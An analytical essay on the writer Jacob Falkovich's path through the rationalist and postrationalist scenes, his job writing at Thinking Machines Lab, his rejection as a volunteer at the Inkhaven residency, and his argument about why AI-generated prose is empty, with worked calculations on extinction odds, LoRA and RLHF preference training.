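In May 2026 Falkovich wrote on Putanumonit that he "became a post rat back in 2019" and then joined "the post rat writing cult over at Ribbonfarm", Venkatesh Rao's blog, which many postrationalists read and some wrote for. Falkovich had announced his weekly Ribbonfarm series, "Predictable Identities", on 20 February 2019 on Putanumonit. If he has the order right, he became a postrationalist in the first seven weeks of that year.

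The series was what Rao called a blogchain, a run of short linked posts modelled on Twitter threads. Falkovich remembers writing 300 words a week, which gave him time for new thoughts while he stayed on one subject for months. He was also discussing a similar subject on LessWrong, where he wrote a review praising an essay that treats social life as an improvised play, in which people keep to their roles so that the scene works. Its author called this a "fake framework", meaning one that is useful without being literally true. Falkovich wrote that it had changed how he lived, and connected it with predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting what will happen next.

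None of this looks like a break with the rationalists. He published his defence of rationalist self-improvement at the end of 2019, after he had supposedly left. In October 2020 he still wrote "we" when he praised the rationalists' record on COVID. His profile still had the line about the meetup when he commented on Metz years later, though people often forget to update profiles. In 2026 he still felt indebted enough to LessWrong to offer to volunteer at Inkhaven, a writing residency linked to its team.

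*The Treacherous Path* probably shows more clearly what changed. Falkovich writes that the way forward is "metarationality", which uses explicit reason to coordinate intuition, social sense and everything else the mind can do. He guesses that the average person reasons explicitly 1% of the time and that a metarationalist might raise this to 3% or 5%, but not to 90%. This gives intuition and social life the weight postrationalists want them to have. But he adds that the idea was already in Yudkowsky's Sequences and that the Center for Applied Rationality teaches it.

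### Do postrationalists have a thesis?

If Falkovich is right about that, it helps their critics. In December 2020, Yudkowsky replied on Twitter to people who complained that others had misdescribed the postrationalist thesis. He asked what thesis they meant and joked that they were "way too post to have a shared thesis".

*Why I'm Not A Postrat*, which is anonymous and quotes the tweet, is also hostile to postrationalists but disagrees with Falkovich. It attributes three main ideas to them. The first is that believing the truth can be bad for the believer, so a person who wants to succeed may do better with fashionable beliefs. The second is that no universal laws govern thought or the physical world, and the third is a roughly Buddhist objection to the gloom and utilitarianism of LessWrong. Falkovich comes closest to the first when he says that following the crowd usually works, but his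 main example is a pandemic, in which fashionable beliefs could make people ill.

The LessWrong user orthonormal (2020) gave a different definition in *Rationalists, Post-Rationalists, And Rationalist-Adjacents*. On this view, rationalists try to build a single probabilistic model of the whole world and use it to make decisions, while postrationalists consider this misguided or impossible. When two parts of a rationalist's model conflict, the rationalist sees a problem to solve, or at least to note, whereas a postrationalist may simply switch to another way of looking at things. In the comments, Gordon Seidoh Worley objected that this defines postrationalists only by what they reject. He thought a positive definition was possible, but only for someone willing to give up the idea that there is one correct set of basic categories.

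Falkovich's essays of 2019 and 2020 are mostly rationalist by orthonormal's test. He uses the improvised play as a useful fiction, but when he writes about the virus he wants the right numbers. His own label may have had more to do with his readers and the people he talked to.

### Tpot and @yashkaf

Rao describes those people in the preface to a collection of his tweets. He recalls that by 2015 Twitter had many well-defined subcultures but still felt like one big public square. Sarah Perry, who wrote for Ribbonfarm with him, was the instigator of what became postrationalist Twitter, and the blog was a landmark for insiders. Tpot, partly an offshoot of that scene, emerged towards the end of a period he dates to roughly 2014–2018. He says its members later wrote Ribbonfarm into their founding story, somewhat awkwardly. He had many friends in tpot but never saw himself as a member, and calls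 himself "a sort of distant uncle".

In *Rational Magic*, published in The New Atlantis, Tara Isabella Burton treats tpot as another name for the postrationalists, whom she describes as former rationalists, or people from nearby movements, who grew disillusioned. Rao's account, by contrast, allows for members who had never been rationalists, and it fits Falkovich better because he was at most partly disillusioned.

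By Rao's dates, Falkovich seems to have arrived late. He started writing for Ribbonfarm in 2019, when the subcultures had largely settled. Rao credits the early response to COVID to Twitter, where crowds of people worked on every aspect of the pandemic at once, and says that he too could react weeks before most people he knew offline. Falkovich credited rationality, but he had followed the same conversations on Twitter.

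As @yashkaf, Falkovich shared links to his posts, polled his followers on whether rationalist self-improvement works, and argued about the pandemic. In April 2022 he published "Explaining the Twitter Postrat Scene", a guide for outsiders, on the rationalist forum LessWrong, where it received 145 points. He says he had become a postrationalist three years earlier.

There is little evidence that he was a prominent member. His guide shows that he knew the scene, and he gained 500 followers after his most popular essay, which is respectable but not huge. Rao names several people who shaped his own years on Twitter, including Perry and the prolific thread-writer Visakan Veeraswamy, but doesn't mention Falkovich.

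## His views on AI and his job at an AI lab

Falkovich wrote little about AI before it became his job. His closest thing to an early position is the bet he offered readers in about 2019, on a 90% chance that humanity survives the century. Spread evenly over eighty years, a 10% risk of extinction comes to about one in 760 a year:

$$1 - 0.9^{1/80} \approx 0.0013$$

Falkovich probably wouldn't have spread it evenly, since he thought the danger was growing. He didn't name a cause, and although AI fits the description, so do nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. He hoped to help prevent extinction "by increasing wisdom".

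This figure deserves less trust than most of the numbers on his blog. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so he loses nothing by getting the odds wrong. He also gave the figure about three years before ChatGPT came out, and he didn't update it in his May 2026 posts about AI. The same reader asked whether he had signed up for cryonics, to have his body frozen in the hope of later revival. He replied that he was "cryocrastinating", because he found the case convincing but felt no urgency. His feelings about extinction also lagged behind his reasoning, since he would bet on a 10% risk but lived as if it were 2%.

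Putanumonit's artificial intelligence category has two posts, neither of them from late 2018 or 2019, when he was answering those questions.

Falkovich once raised AI safety in a LessWrong comment on the history of factory safety. He argued that the usual remedies for social problems, raising awareness and appointing someone to deal with them, often make things worse. For example, he said a campaign for HPV vaccination in Texas lowered uptake because the vaccine became a sign of supporting the Democrats. He thought factories became safer because the problem was solvable and the people who could solve it had a direct financial incentive to do so. He ended by asking how to apply this to AI safety, but didn't offer an answer.

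The incentive is the harder part to copy. American states began in the early twentieth century to make employers pay for injuries at work whoever was at fault, and injuries were common enough for the bills to matter. A company can't pay out more than it owns, though. If it has a probability $p$ of causing harm $H$ and is worth $V$, it can expect to pay

$$p \cdot \min(H, V)$$

If a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $0.5 billion because it can't pay more than it is worth. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. For the incentive to work for AI, it would have to take effect before the disaster, for example through compulsory insurance or fines for smaller failures.

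### A writer at Thinking Machines Lab

Falkovich described the end of his job search in *Cult Writing*, a Putanumonit post from 26 May 2026. In his June 2025 advertisement, he had invited readers to look between the lines of ten years of posts and find a product and operations person. He joked that Thinking Machines Lab read the actual lines and hired him as a writer.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. Its website describes it as a research and product company that aims to make AI easier to understand and customise. The company says that scientists' understanding of the most advanced AI systems lags behind what those systems can do, and that only a few top labs know how to train them. Its product Tinker lets developers fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on the developers' own examples, without running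 the hardware themselves.

One of the company's research posts, "LoRA Without Regret", is about a way of making fine-tuning cheap. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the developer trains only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

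Falkovich's name isn't on that post. Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*, credits its four posts from September and October 2025 to Kevin Lu, John Schulman, Jeremy Bernstein and Horace He, three of them with unnamed colleagues. He had just arrived, and company writers often work on texts published under other people's names, so the missing credit is weak evidence about what he does there. He says his employer pays him "to have ideas about AI and writing".

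### Why Inkhaven turned him down

Inkhaven, a residency whose participants must publish 500 words a day, held its second session in April 2026. Falkovich jokes that it is a cult, but writes that everyone seemed to write their daily words and have a good time. As a volunteer, he had offered to review people's blogs, share some tips and describe the odd path of his writing career.

According to Putanumonit, the LessWrong team replied that they weren't interested in working with someone employed by an "AI capabilities company", a label used in the AI safety world for a firm that makes AI systems more powerful. Falkovich suggested that they write down which capabilities they thought dangerous, and whether what Thinking Machines was developing was particularly bad. He pointed out that every technology company is now trying to make some AI better at something. He says he got no response. This is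 only his account, and he paraphrases the team's reply except for the phrase "AI capabilities company".

Such a refusal can't do much to slow AI directly, since helping a blogger fix an introduction doesn't make any model more powerful. The case for it has to rest on the reputation of jobs at these companies. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone may want those jobs to carry a stigma, so that fewer talented people take them. With a flat rule, organisers also don't have to investigate each volunteer's duties or make exceptions for old friends of the community like Falkovich.

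But the rule treats a writer like an engineer who designs training runs, and it cuts off people who might raise safety concerns inside the companies. Others in AI safety apply different standards. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists a member of Thinking Machines' technical staff as a mentor. The mentor works on forecasting and the risks AI poses to society, and had previously done safety research, some of it at MATS, so the programme could consider more than their employer.

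Falkovich isn't the only person to ask critics to put their accusation in writing. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics say their work will destroy the world but offer no standard argument to answer. The three run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated their insistence on empirical evidence.

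It is fair to want a reason one can argue with, but the LessWrong team could defend their label without listing every dangerous capability. They could ask whether a company makes general-purpose models stronger or cheaper to train, or only uses them. The label would then not apply to a bank that adds a chatbot to its website, and Falkovich's point about every technology company would be much weaker.

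Thinking Machines would be a harder case. It publishes training methods that work for almost any purpose, including removing a model's safeguards. This should count against the company for people who mainly fear that dangerous abilities will spread, but in its favour for those who mainly fear a few labs controlling the technology. Falkovich doesn't say which worries him more.

He also gives, apparently without noticing, a better reason for caution than the one he reports. He promises that if he has any good ideas about AI and writing, he is "certainly going to tell everyone at work". At Inkhaven he would have read drafts by people who had come to improve their prose, and some might have minded if what he learned from them ended up in a product. He gives no sign that the team had this in mind, and a promise of confidentiality might have addressed the concern.

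### What he thinks is wrong with AI prose

Without a place at Inkhaven, Falkovich announced his own series on writing and AI. He followed *Cult Writing* with *Slop Readers* on 28 May 2026 and "By Chains or by Promises" on 2 June, both on Putanumonit. As of 5 September, he had posted nothing newer on the blog.

Falkovich thinks people who complain about "slop", the usual insult for careless AI-generated text, have two different objections. Some look for signs of AI writing, such as em-dashes, or use the AI-detection program Pangram. Others, like the essayist Sam Kriss, object that the text doesn't tell them anything. Falkovich agrees with the second group. His example is a caterer's website that promises a "flavour movement" when the customer wants to know about grilled meat.

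He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a better version with one short prompt and didn't edit the result. Claude wrote about a home-built 500-gallon smoker, brisket at $24 a pound, a $200 deposit and a refusal to cook chicken. Falkovich found the text slightly obnoxious, but a customer could at least use it to decide whether to order.

He thinks AI can write a decent paragraph, but that it writes bad ones because it has nothing it wants to tell anyone. He says this isn't a claim about consciousness, at least not yet, and that language models want a good mark in an English composition exam in the loose sense that rivers want the sea. The people who rated their answers during training graded like teachers with a checklist. They rewarded paragraphs that sounded literary, without asking whether they would still be thinking about the essay a month later. Now, he adds, models grade other models.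 Readers who hunt for em-dashes use the same checklist, but mark down what the raters rewarded.

The mathematics of this kind of training supports him on the checklist. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters choose the more ornate of two otherwise equal paragraphs 60% of the time. The difference between the two scores, $r_A - r_B$, is then $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from its earlier behaviour. The best compromise multiplies the odds of the ornate version by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With a light penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 58, and a model that used to write ornately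 10% of the time now does so more than 86% of the time.

The same calculation works for any preference, which poses a problem for the rest of his explanation. If raters had slightly preferred prices and opening hours, the model's answers would have been full of them, and in Falkovich's loose sense of the word, it would "want" to inform people. The missing volition he describes may therefore partly result from what the raters happened to reward.

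Falkovich concludes that a model can't write well if someone only tells it to "write something for my catering page", because the person has given it no substance and it won't add its own. Yet his own short prompt for catering text produced a page of substance. Either he put the details in the prompt, or Claude made up the smoker and the prices, in which case the text reads well but is useless to a real caterer. He doesn't show the prompt, so readers can't tell which. If Claude did invent the details, a caterer needs to supply the facts as well as the desire to share them.

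### "Just publish the prompt"

His advice to writers follows from his view that substance comes from people. Someone who tells a model exactly what to say, to whom and why has already done the important part, so they might as well publish those instructions and skip the model. He recognises some lines in the blog *Terminally Drifting* as AI-written, but he calls it sloppy rather than slop because its author did extensive research and had a point to make about romance in China. He still wishes the author had written it all himself. He also sees little sense in human writers removing phrases that might look like AI, since he says readers who care about that aren't interested in the content anyway. He praises LessWrong's readers for having no taste and so paying attention to the substance.

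Kriss goes further and argues that people with good ideas wouldn't need AI to write for them. Falkovich partly agrees. He thinks finding the ideas is "the whole effort of writing" and expressing them is easy, but admits he has had ten years of practice. That is a large concession, because someone writing in a second language may know exactly what they mean and still produce a prompt that few people would want to read. Falkovich's stronger argument is that people who let a model write for them never get that practice.

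He imagines someone answering that they don't have ten years, because AI will surpass every human writer on a particular day in August 2027. Falkovich calls this "cope" and says that anyone who believes it has already handed over their thinking, to Scott Alexander if not to AI. He notes that Alexander still writes every day. Falkovich is joking about people who use someone else's forecast as an excuse, and he offers no date of his own. He writes that volition is all human "for now", which leaves room for that to change.

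He would like to build a model that is "great at coaching people to write well". By his own argument, this is more promising than a model that writes for people, because the person would still decide what to say and get the practice. It would also suit a company that sells customisable AI. He doesn't explain how he would train it, and his criticism of the raters applies here too. If users score the coach after each session, it will learn to give advice that feels good. A fairer test would compare people's unaided writing before and after a few months of coaching, and ask readers a month later which pieces they remember. That would take far longer than collecting ratings and yield far less training data.
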